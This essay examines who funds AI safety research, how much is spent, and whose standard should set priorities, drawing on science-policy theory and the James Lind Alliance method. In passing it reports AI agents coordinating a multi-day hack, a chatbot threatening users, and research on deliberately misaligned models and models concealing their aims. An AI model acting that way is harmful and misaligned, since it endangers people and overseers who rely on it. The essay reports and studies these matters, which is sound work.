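# Setting priorities for AI safety research funding: who decides and by what standard

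## Who pays for AI safety research, and how much

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Three groups pay for it. Developers of advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety researchers and give some help to outsiders. Philanthropic donors fund nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. Governments run institutes and grant programmes with public money.

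Spending has risen steeply. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million in 2024 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Each funder chooses what to fund by its own standard, and nobody is responsible for reconciling these standards.

### What the research is

Some AI safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities before companies release them. For example, they check whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a computer network. They give the model the dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in, and measure how far it gets. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government, tests leading models before the public can use them.

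Training adjusts billions of numbers in a modern AI model until its outputs are good, so people can observe the model's behaviour but often cannot explain it. Interpretability researchers try to explain it by studying the model's inner workings. DARPA, the US military's research agency, objects in its research agenda *AI Forge* (2026) that many current methods show only correlations, such as between a feature and an answer. It wants methods that identify which internal mechanism causes a decision and predict how that mechanism will behave under stress.

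Other researchers study how AI agents behave in large groups. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, instead of only answering questions. Agents that behave well alone may behave badly in large groups. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 2026, five funders, including Google DeepMind and the foundation Schmidt Sciences, offered a combined total of up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the online grant platform Manifund.

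This research is hard to separate from ordinary product improvement, because a model that does what its user intends is safer and also sells better. DARPA defines another field, AI control, as techniques for building systems that reliably execute human intent, which any paying customer also wants. The agency argues that industry neglects such problems because they lack immediate commercial applications, yet it also expects that work on them can speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies. Both can be true, since a problem may not be worth any single firm's effort even if every firm would profit from the solution. An experiment done for safety may therefore also improve products, and a funder has to decide whether to classify it by its purpose or its effect.

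Funders differ on what counts as AI safety research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks applicants to its grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, for research that would not happen without the money (*Grants*). That excludes most of what a developer would do for its customers anyway. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, groups model safety with defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, under the name "AI resilience". A strict definition prevents product work from being counted as safety work, but it also excludes research that reduces harm and is profitable. A loose definition includes almost anything. Any figure for AI safety spending therefore depends on the definition used, and for developers the choice probably changes the figure by a large factor.

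### What each payer can offer

A developer has money, computing power and its own models. The models matter most because nobody else can supply them. When a company keeps a model's weights secret, outsiders can study the model's inner workings only with the company's consent.

The biggest recent offers from AI companies to outside researchers have come in kind. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a new British biosecurity lab £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to relevant models, and that Anthropic promised it up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Neither offered cash grants. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab will use AI to strengthen Britain against biological threats. That is different from making AI systems safe, so the lab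 is a borderline case. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the chipmaker has pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to AI safety researchers in the UK, again as capacity rather than grant money. These gifts help with the computing costs of technical research, but they cannot pay salaries. Their stated value presumably reflects the price the giver charges, which may be well above what the gift costs to supply.

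Developers' cash funding for outsiders looks much smaller, judging by published figures. The best-documented channel is the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, puts the whole fund at over $10 million in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and judged that the fund was winding down.

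Donors mainly contribute money, which they can spend quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its funds from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Donors can also pay for computing, but they cannot give researchers access to closed models. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for talent.

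Governments contribute public money and have a standing that private outsiders lack. AISI works with the leading companies on the safety and security of their models, and companies give it models to test before release. Its grants are modest. The Challenge Fund pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project and decides case by case whether to help with computing. Most of AISI's budget is spent on other things, including its own research staff.

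The American programme AI Forge is meant to combine universities' researchers with companies' models and computing, because some research needs both. DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed it with a standards centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In January 2026 the sponsors held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. This produced an agenda of 15 research challenges under three headings: interpretability, control, and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* outlines a later version that adds a fourth heading, AI assurance, which covers how to verify an AI system's results and justify continued trust in it.

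Only US universities and military academies may apply to AI Forge. A governing council picks the winners, who get twelve months and then demonstrate their results. The programme normally expects them to share what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, so rival labs can use it. The size of a project has been uncertain. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or higher, whereas GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first cycle. That cap covers labour and overhead but not computing, which has no fixed ceiling. Demand seems ample, since DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities to register their interest. The sponsors have not given a total budget in any of these descriptions, so AI Forge's funding is hard to compare with the donors'.

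### The sums for 2025 and 2026

Most of the donor figures below come from Manifund, which warns that many are best guesses from public information. The figures for Coefficient Giving come from the organization itself. The British budget comes from DSIT (2025), the government department that houses AISI, and covers financial years that begin in April.

| Payer | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure means |
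|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B expected | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding; $168M in 2024 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M expected | Manifund's estimate, based on the AI resilience programme |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M expected | Mostly other people's money, which Longview directs as an adviser; 2026 is a target |
| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M | The 2026 ceiling covers all its focus areas, including some outside AI |
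| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M expected | Its own plan; over $60M in hand by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | The 2026 sum includes $29M from Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M expected | First round of a new fund; Moskovitz is among the donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M expected | Estimate for 2025; private communication for 2026 |
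| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M expected | AI safety only, a small part of its science funding |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66M | £60M planned | The whole institute, staff and testing included |
| US AI Forge | none | no total | Up to $1.5M per project in the first cycle, computing extra |
| Developers' own research | no comparable total | no comparable total | Companies do not publish one |

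Coefficient Giving's budget has grown about sixfold in two years. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant that year, $160 million to start a research organisation called Resolution under Geoffrey Irving, nearly equals everything it committed in 2024. Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for moving so fast. Its leaders think AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors and want the field to be large enough by then to use the money well, since organisations need time to hire and expand. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now its main constraint. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams, which means over $20 million in grants per person each year.

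Funders can commit money well before they pay it out. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three, so much of the $1 billion for 2026 will presumably reach researchers later. Totals also depend on which grants are counted. For 2025, Manifund lists $409 million from Coefficient, while Coefficient reports $351 million. Both figures are correct, but Manifund adds up the public grant lists of two whole funds, while Coefficient counts only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations).

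The OpenAI Foundation's row is the least certain in the table. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (June 2026) that the Foundation was working to finalise more than $130 million in resilience grants, which cover four areas including model safety. It had not published a list of recipients by November, so AI safety in the narrow sense could receive most of that money or very little. The zero for 2025 is more certain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports about $41 million in grants that year, and $40.5 million went to community organisations, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. With holdings that large, the Foundation could outspend every other donor in the table.

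Overlaps are harder to remove. Moskovitz's money appears in three of the rows, through Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Longview directs gifts from donors who may appear elsewhere under their own names. AISI's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, combines money from all three kinds of payer. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, and nobody has published how much each gave.

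The donor rows, overlaps included, add up to roughly $500 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, so private giving more than tripled in a year. Coefficient still controls over half of it, though its share fell from about 70 per cent to about 55. These numbers are rough, and the missing 2025 figure for Astralis makes the growth look slightly larger than it was, but the pattern would hold even after fairly large corrections.

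Public funding is growing more slowly, if it is growing at all. DSIT planned £60 million a year for AISI from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government announced £120 million for the institute, for testing, research and technical standards. EconoTimes does not give a period for that sum or say whether it adds to the earlier plan. The budget rises by half if the £120 million is new money over the same four years, but does not rise if it restates two years of the old plan.

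The largest gap is in the last row, developers' own spending. Developers may well spend more than all the donors combined on work they call safety, or they may not. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, says only that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety. Even if every company published a figure, the figures would not be comparable until the companies agreed on where safety research ends and product work begins.

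### Whose standard

Developers choose their own research by commercial criteria such as product quality, reputation and the cost of complying with rules. Research chosen this way can still reduce harm, but developers may not fund useful research that doesn't meet these criteria.

An external standard for choosing research is one set by someone other than the organisation doing or selling the work. Coefficient Giving applies such a standard. It says it looks for the most important and neglected problems and turns down good proposals to leave room for its main bets. But it is a private body spending its own or other donors' private money, so researchers who think its priorities are wrong have no right to an answer, though they can argue with its staff or look for another donor.

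A standard is publicly accountable only if whoever sets it publishes it, outsiders can contest it, and the body that applies it answers to the public for its decisions. AI Forge partly meets these conditions, because its sponsors are public agencies that publish their research challenges and revisit them every six months. But eight AI companies helped settle the first list, so the firms whose neglect the programme is supposed to correct helped decide how to correct it. The programme's aim is national security, which only partly overlaps with the wider public's interest in avoiding harm.

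Legitimacy underlies all of this. It is the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept, which is different from the skill to decide well. A developer's engineers may know better than anyone which experiment on their own model would be most informative, but that knowledge gives them no authority over the people the model might hurt. An elected government has a much better claim to decide, but it may decide badly. A donor has every right to give money away, but one who supplies half of a field's private funding also determines, in practice, what many of its researchers work on.

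Suppose there is only enough money for one more interpretability project. A developer might want a tool that explains why its product fails for paying customers. A defence agency might want one that soldiers can use to audit a system in the field. A donor who fears catastrophe might prefer a method for catching a model that conceals its aims, which few customers are asking for today. All three are AI safety research on a reasonable definition, so choosing between them requires deciding whose standard should prevail.

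## Deciding who should have a say

Scientists, elected governments, the wider public, developers and donors all have some claim to choose which AI safety research gets funded. Scientists and developers base their claim mainly on what they know. Governments and the public base theirs on who would be harmed by mistakes, and donors base theirs on the freedom to spend their own money.

### Scientists

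The classic case for letting scientists decide comes from *The Republic of Science* (1962) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. He asks how a group could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle fastest. If each person takes a share of the pieces and works alone, they get almost nowhere, because few pieces in any one share fit together. They do best working in full view of one another, so that everyone can respond as soon as someone places a piece. A supervisor who dictated the moves would limit the group to what one person can work out. Polanyi thinks research works the same way, with scientists reading each other's results and picking the next problem that suits their own skills.

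Someone still has to allocate the money, and no scientist can judge more than a small part of science. Polanyi argues that scientists can share a common standard of merit because each can also judge neighbouring fields, and these overlaps form chains that connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. He thinks funders, public or private, should follow that standard.

He also thought that nobody could aim research at public benefit, writing that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His example was a BBC programme in January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell were asked what technical uses relativity might have. Neither could think of any, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

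This argument doesn't transfer easily to AI safety. Polanyi was defending academic science pursued for its own sake. He left industrial and government laboratories out of his argument, and he accepted that scientists might willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency. AI safety research has a public purpose by definition. His example also supports directing research, since the atomic bomb came from a huge directed programme with a fixed goal.

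Michael Polanyi's 1962 essay "The Republic of Science" judges research by its plausibility, originality and scientific value, which includes accuracy, importance to the rest of science and intrinsic interest. None of these criteria measures how much harm the research would prevent. The physicist Alvin Weinberg tried to fill this gap a year later with criteria that included social merit. Retesting an old safeguard on a new model is unoriginal work, but a hospital that relies on the model may need it more than a discovery. Polanyi also compares scientists to people solving a jigsaw puzzle together, each adjusting to what the others have done. Outside researchers can't adjust to results that a developer keeps to itself.

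Polanyi's best evidence against central planning is an episode he took part in. In 1945 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked its committees to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. The Society eventually singled out seven recommendations, which had little effect. Polanyi had opposed the exercise from the start, so he was not a neutral witness. Still, the episode should worry anyone who draws up a list of research challenges, even a committee of experts, since scientists compiled these lists.

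Other critics doubt that scientists' self-government is as disinterested as Polanyi suggests. According to *If Science Is a Public Good…*, self-government concentrated state money in the institutions and projects that scientific elites considered most worthy. Schauz and Kaldewey, in *Why Do Concepts Matter in Science Policy?*, recount that the journalist Daniel Greenberg found the same lobbying, rhetoric and ideology in American science funding after 1945 as in other politics. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence seriously but would moderate his conclusions. For AI safety, a moderate version would let researchers judge which approach to a problem is promising, without letting them alone decide which problems matter most.

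Britain has a rule of roughly this kind, the Haldane principle. In the popular version, which Edgerton (2018) describes in *Haldane principle's centenary is a good time to bury its myth*, governments may set research budgets but researchers decide how to spend them. The legal version, in the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, is much narrower. It covers only decisions on individual research proposals, which should follow an evaluation of quality and likely impact, such as peer review. Ministers must "have regard to" the principle when they fund or direct the research councils, which is weaker than a duty to obey it. The principle doesn't stop them from favouring one field over another. An earlier government, quoted on the blog Soft Machines, said the principle recognised ministers' role in "long-term and large-scale strategic investment decisions".

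Edgerton (2019), in *Lessons from the past*, calls the Haldane principle an invention of the 1960s, although people usually trace it to a 1918 report by Lord Haldane. Haldane knew that government departments did most of the research, and he wanted semi-independent councils to work alongside them.

Convention probably protects researchers more than the law does. Salmon (2026), in *The future relationship between politics and research in the UK*, notes that successive science ministers have refused to overrule funding decisions, even when doing so would have made them look good. But conventions can change, and the opposition Conservatives said in September 2026 that the principle would not stop them from defunding research they consider "bizarre", according to Times Higher Education's *Haldane won’t stop us defunding ‘bizarre’ research, Tories say* (2026). The wording of the Act seems to support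 that claim for whole fields of research. AISI has even less protection because it is part of a government department, and the statutory principle applies to the research councils.

### Elected governments

In the 1940s, the United States debated who should control federal research funding. Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia, wanted a federal science agency under a director appointed by the president. The agency would direct research toward social and economic needs, spread money across the regions and keep patents on publicly funded work in public hands. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, replied with *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945). He wanted the money to go to the best basic research, and he wanted a board of people from outside government to choose the director, so that politicians couldn't demand quick results.

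Kilgore's side argued that taxpayers fund the research, live with its consequences, and can vote out whoever spends the money badly. President Truman found this convincing enough to veto a bill close to Bush's plan in 1947, objecting that it handed public money and national policy to people who were essentially private citizens. The National Science Foundation, now one of AI Forge's sponsors, was created through a compromise in 1950. The president appoints its director and board, while scientists review the proposals. The delay hurt both sides, because by then the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission were already paying for much of American physics.

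Elections give voters little say in which research gets funded, however. Hardly anyone votes on the balance between interpretability and control, so officials decide, and they often depend on industry for advice, as AI Forge's sponsors did for their first agenda. A government also answers only to its own voters, but an AI system built in one country can harm people in many others.

### The public

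In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its priorities match those that informed representatives of the public would agree on. This standard doesn't depend on scientists' own preferences or the next election. In the deliberation he imagines, the representatives start with their own preferences, revise them after experts explain what each line of research might achieve, and revise them again after hearing one another's needs. Experts who have no stake in the outcome then estimate how likely each research programme is to produce the results people want. The representatives choose among the programmes, by vote if they can't agree, and rule out research that breaks moral limits.

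Kitcher rejects what he calls vulgar democracy, in which people's uninformed preferences settle the agenda. He requires actual institutions to arrive at roughly the priorities that the ideal deliberation would have produced, but no one has to hold that deliberation.

That is a weakness as well as a strength. If nobody holds the deliberation, nobody knows its outcome, and every funder can say that informed citizens would have agreed with its grants. If it is held, the outcome depends heavily on who informs the participants. Experts disagree widely about whether AI systems could escape human control, and a panel that hears mainly from worried experts will probably rank research on that risk higher than one that hears mainly from sceptics.

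### Developers, and the people who bear the risk

Developers know their systems best and control access to them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that frontier labs are in a "unique position" to do research that requires advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that good safety work has to be closely integrated with building and deploying models. Both points are plausible reasons for developers to do certain research, but it doesn't follow that they should decide what other research gets done. OpenAI concedes that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. It also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, AISI's pooled fund, through AISI's existing selection process, so even a developer can accept funding research without choosing the projects.

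Economists have reason to expect developers to choose badly, because markets tend to undersupply public goods. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that people can use without using it up and that nobody can be kept from using. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays the whole cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit. Each company can also wait for a rival to pay.

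Suppose a method for detecting hidden aims in models would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of three developers $4 million and everyone else a total of $100 million. No developer would pay for it alone. Together they would save $12 million, enough to cover the cost, but each would do better if the other two paid. If the method saved each developer only $3 million, they would lose money even if they split the cost, though it would still be worth more than ten times its cost to society.

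Not all safety research fits this description. A company can profit from making its own product reliable, and it can keep the technique secret. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety measures advance AI capabilities, which gives a developer a reason to fund them and perhaps a reason not to share them. They discuss what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, an actor or set of actors with enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, but a developer that expected a disaster to destroy its business might be in the same position. If the argument is right, the shortage should therefore be mainly of research whose benefits go to outsiders.

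A shortage is a reason for someone else to pay, but it doesn't settle who should choose what to fund. To answer that, many democratic theorists add the premise that people should have some say in decisions that affect their interests. Shareholders can vote on a company's directors, and a foundation's trustees often choose their own successors, but someone who loses their savings to an AI-run fraud usually has no vote in either case.

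Taken literally, the premise would give everyone on earth a vote on nearly everything. A milder, more workable version requires decision-makers to publish their reasons and give affected people a real way to object. National governments meet only part of this requirement. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and those that mainly use it can leave cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers.

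### Donors

Free societies let people give their money away, and a field with many donors can try many different approaches and move quickly. The political philosopher Rob Reich accepts much of this but thinks it leaves out donors' power. In *Just Giving* (2018), he argues that a large foundation shapes public life but has no customers or voters to answer to. It can outlive its founder, and it usually gets a tax break, so other taxpayers share the cost of the donor's preferences.

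Reich thinks foundations could still be justified in a democracy. Because they answer to nobody, they can pay for risky, long-term experiments that companies and governments avoid, and the public can later take up whatever works.

AI safety is a fairly good example of donors experimenting with work that few governments wanted at the time. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was making grants in the field by 2015, while the British government didn't set up the body that became AISI until 2023. The argument that private donors support many different approaches is weaker here, because Coefficient still dominates private giving. Some donors also have financial stakes in AI companies.

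Several critics argue that this small circle has shaped what the field believes. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities in AI safety: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They found that these activities reinforce one another, and that many of the people involved share ideas from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. These findings are good evidence of a close network but weaker evidence about whether its priorities are mistaken, because a small group that had spotted a real danger early would probably look much the same.

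In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that the study of human extinction rests on values few people hold, and they call for more democratic ways of judging such risks. They also said that senior scholars had privately worried that criticism would cost them funding from the movement's donors. This doesn't show that any donor punished a critic, but the fear of losing funding can itself narrow a field when researchers have few other places to apply.

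The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch criticizes the calculation behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, note that under this view even a 1 per cent chance of affecting a virtually endless line of future generations will outweigh any harm that affects only people alive today. The probability comes from experts' opinions about something unprecedented, so the result looks more exact than it is. It also looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but it leaves out rights and dignity because they are hard to count.

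This is a serious objection to one reason for funding the research, but there can be others. If a catastrophe could happen within a few years, as Coefficient's leaders seem to believe, preventing it matters to people alive now, and the argument doesn't need astronomical numbers. Müller and Spielkamp's evidence of political influence is also thin. An Open Philanthropy fellowship programme placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. That shows access, but not that the fellow changed any policy.

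The complaint about who decides is harder to answer, because it would apply even if the donors were right about everything. Their defenders can reply that public funders aren't ready to take over. AISI's budget is a small fraction of Coefficient's, and public agencies can be slow or too close to industry. These are good reasons to let donors keep giving, but much weaker reasons to let them make every decision alone.

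### Knowledge and authority

The philosopher David Estlund answers anyone who claims authority on the basis of expertise by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows far more than a patient about an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it, because the patient lives with the result. Similarly, a developer's engineers don't gain the authority to choose between research on fraud and research on engineered pandemics just by knowing the model well, because that choice also depends on how much each harm matters.

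Authority can't replace knowledge either, since a parliament can vote money for a research programme that has no chance of working. Polanyi's example of political damage is the Soviet Union, which stopped genetics research for 25 years.

The work could be divided as Kitcher does, with the public judging how bad the harms are and experts judging which research might reduce them. But experts would also have to judge how likely the harms are, and much of the dispute in AI safety is about that likelihood. Many of those experts work for developers or depend on the same few donors. A fair procedure therefore needs rules about which experts take part and what they may vote on.

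### How patients and clinicians set research priorities

British medicine has such a procedure. The James Lind Alliance, a non-profit that began in 2004, helps patients, their carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. More than 150 of these partnerships have published their priorities, according to Crocker, Moore and colleagues, in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*. The guidebook of the James Lind Alliance (2021) sets out the method, which typically takes 12 to 18 months:

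1. A steering group forms, often with about 12 members drawn from patients, carers and clinicians. An independent adviser chairs it. The group publishes its plan, and members declare their interests.
2. The group surveys patients, carers and clinicians about which questions they want research to answer.
3. An information specialist discards replies that are off the topic and merges the rest into summary questions, usually 40 to 70, with a record that links each one to the original replies.
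4. The specialist checks these questions against existing research and removes any that it has already answered.
5. A second survey cuts the list to 20 or 30.
6. Between 12 and 30 patients, carers and clinicians meet for a day and agree on a Top 10.
7. The partnership publishes the list, takes it to funders and tracks what happens.

The workshop is designed to keep loud or senior people from dominating. Participants rank the questions before they arrive, and their name badges omit titles. They split into three mixed groups, where each person says in turn which questions they consider most and least important, and each group then ranks the full list. The organisers combine the rankings, and participants revise the combined list in new mixed groups. The organisers then combine the results again, and the whole room settles the Top 10, voting if discussion fails.

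Drug companies and other commercial interests can't take part in the ranking, and they can't fund a partnership directly if they might profit from the outcome. Researchers who don't also treat patients have no vote, though they can help in other ways. The Alliance excludes both groups from the ranking because it believes they already have plenty of influence over medical research.

Tatum's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* found that 17 per cent of 525 Top 10 priorities had led to funded research. The share rises to 45 per cent if looser outcomes, such as a funder's commissioning brief, are included. Priorities near the top of a list did better. The analysis had no comparison group, so some of the studies might have gone ahead anyway.

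Interviews suggest that researchers tend to cite a James Lind Alliance partnership's Top 10 priorities in support of studies they already wanted to do. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues spoke to 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships. They heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority, and some interviewees worried that applicants would present a favourite project as fitting a broadly worded priority. One funder did issue a call for proposals based on a priority, but it didn't consult the partnership and worded the call so badly that nobody could write a proposal.

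Chronic Lyme disease is the most relevant case for AI, because doctors dispute the nature of the illness itself. The partnership's vote was fair, but it didn't settle that dispute. The partnership needed clinical researchers' help but couldn't recruit any to its steering group, and seven years later no British research had addressed its priorities.

### What would carry over to AI

The voting rules would transfer most easily. A partnership on AI safety could take evidence from developers' staff and from researchers who live on safety grants, but give neither group a vote on the final ranking. It could also copy the practice of publishing a record that links each priority to the original replies, so outsiders could see where an idea was dropped or reworded.

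Choosing the voters is harder, because patients know their illness from experience but nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. Many people have dealt with deepfake fraud or a wrong automated decision. A panel of them would have real knowledge, but it would probably lean towards present harms. AlgorithmWatch might welcome that, but it would bias the ranking just as a panel of longtermists would. Citizens chosen by lot, who hear from experts on several sides, would be closer to Kitcher's idea. People whose job is to handle failures, such as bank fraud investigators and network defenders, could take the place of clinicians.

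Checking whether a question has already been answered would also be less reliable in AI than in medicine. Medical researchers conduct systematic reviews, searching the world's studies on a question, but in AI the answer may be in a developer's unpublished files. Developers would have to tell the partnership which questions they had already studied, and the partnership would have few ways to verify what they said.

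The panel should probably rank harms and let experts work out which research would reduce those at the top of the list. One organiser told Staley and colleagues that patients would never raise some basic science questions that could turn out to be crucial, and a panel could easily miss interpretability for the same reason. The experts could draw on agendas such as the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of technical priorities. Some panel members should stay involved while the experts choose the research. When a public funder asked for a survey of how the health service manages incontinence in disabled children, for example, parents pointed out that it would miss everything families did themselves. The researchers added this to their successful application, and two of the parents joined the study.

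Ranking harms would also keep the priorities current for longer, because people's views about which harms are worst probably change more slowly than the models do. A partnership typically needs at least a year, and a list of technical questions could be out of date before it finished. The panel could meet every year or two while experts revised the projects every six months, as AI Forge does with its challenges.

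A partnership of this kind would still need a funder that agreed in advance to act on the result. If Coefficient set aside a tenth of what it expects to commit in 2026, the panel would direct about $100 million, more than AISI plans to spend in a year.

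## What developers fund by their own criteria

An outside funder who wants to pay for research that wouldn't otherwise happen needs to know what developers will pay for anyway. Companies say little about how they choose, so outsiders have to infer their priorities from what they publish and what they stand to gain from it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) did both in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 papers on safe AI development, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, into research areas. For each area, they asked how the work would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

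### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

A reputation for safety helps a company recruit scientists and win customers, and a public failure can damage it quickly. In 2023 Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and threatened users. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour acceptable even on unusual inputs, makes such failures less likely.

Regulation can encourage or discourage research. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, so a company would gain from a method that removes one person's data from a model without retraining it from scratch. But a company that builds a deceptive model to study deception may give lawmakers a reason to regulate. If one of its products later deceives someone, the study is also evidence that the company knew about the danger.

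Research that makes models more useful brings in revenue directly, and learning from human feedback is the best example. People pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested the method in 2017 as a way to give an AI system a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. With about 900 human judgements, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

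Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research. Its commercial value became obvious in 2022, when OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

But people can't reliably judge an answer they don't understand, and they sometimes prefer flattery to the truth. Researchers have proposed remedies such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person picks the winner. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to focus on methods that were ready to use and to do less work on speculative ones like debate. So commercial criteria can leave gaps within a popular research area as well as between areas.

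Judging safety research by its usefulness to a product can also count against it. A company that sells an AI agent to run a supply chain wants it to make long plans and pursue them persistently, but the same traits worry people who study whether AI systems might seek power. A fix that weakened those traits would make the product worse.

### What three companies published

| Research area | Papers | What a company might gain or lose, according to Delaney and colleagues |
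|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 (39%) | More helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Helps recruit technical staff and explain decisions to regulators |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Evidence of safety for regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Might make agents less capable |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | More reliable answers |
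| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Little benefit to current products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | May alarm the public and create legal risk |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Agents cooperate better, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Little publicity value |

Human feedback and interpretability account for more than 60 per cent of the papers. The commercial explanation fits human feedback well but interpretability less so, because interpretability benefited products indirectly and customers hardly noticed the benefit. Anthropic wrote roughly two thirds of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than any incentive common to the industry.

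It is easy to find a commercial reason for research that a company has already done. The same researchers counted the papers and analysed the incentives, so the match between paper counts and incentives is weak evidence that incentives drove the choices. A better test is their prediction that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would remain unattractive to companies.

### How the predictions turned out

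A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault and test cures, as biologists do with mice. By 2025 developers were publishing plenty of this work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists an Anthropic paper that tested lie detectors on a collection of dishonest models. It also lists OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other ways.

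This prediction was mostly wrong, although Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic pioneered the approach and might continue with it. They probably underestimated how soon the subject would matter to products. If a little bad training data can make a model behave badly in general, any company that trains models has a reason to find out why.

The prediction about multi-agent safety has done better, even though a developer is now helping to pay for it. In June 2026 Google DeepMind announced the $10 million call for proposals with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charitable arm and ARIA, a British public research agency. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) sets out four priorities:

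- realistic environments for testing many agents at once, such as simulated markets
- the science of how groups of agents gain abilities or become unstable
- secure systems for agents' identities, reputations and commitments
- methods for monitoring large populations of agents and limiting the harm they do

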